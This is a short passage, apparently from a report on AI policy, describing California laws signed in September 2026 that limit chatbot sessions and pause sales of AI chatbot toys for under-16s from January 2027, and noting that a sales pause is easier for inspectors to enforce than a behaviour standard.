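California has since gone further on children's products. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of laws in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. According to toynews-online.biz, the state will also pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027. Inspectors can enforce a pause much more easily than a safety standard because they only need to check whether a toy contains a chatbot, not how it behaves over an hour's conversation.
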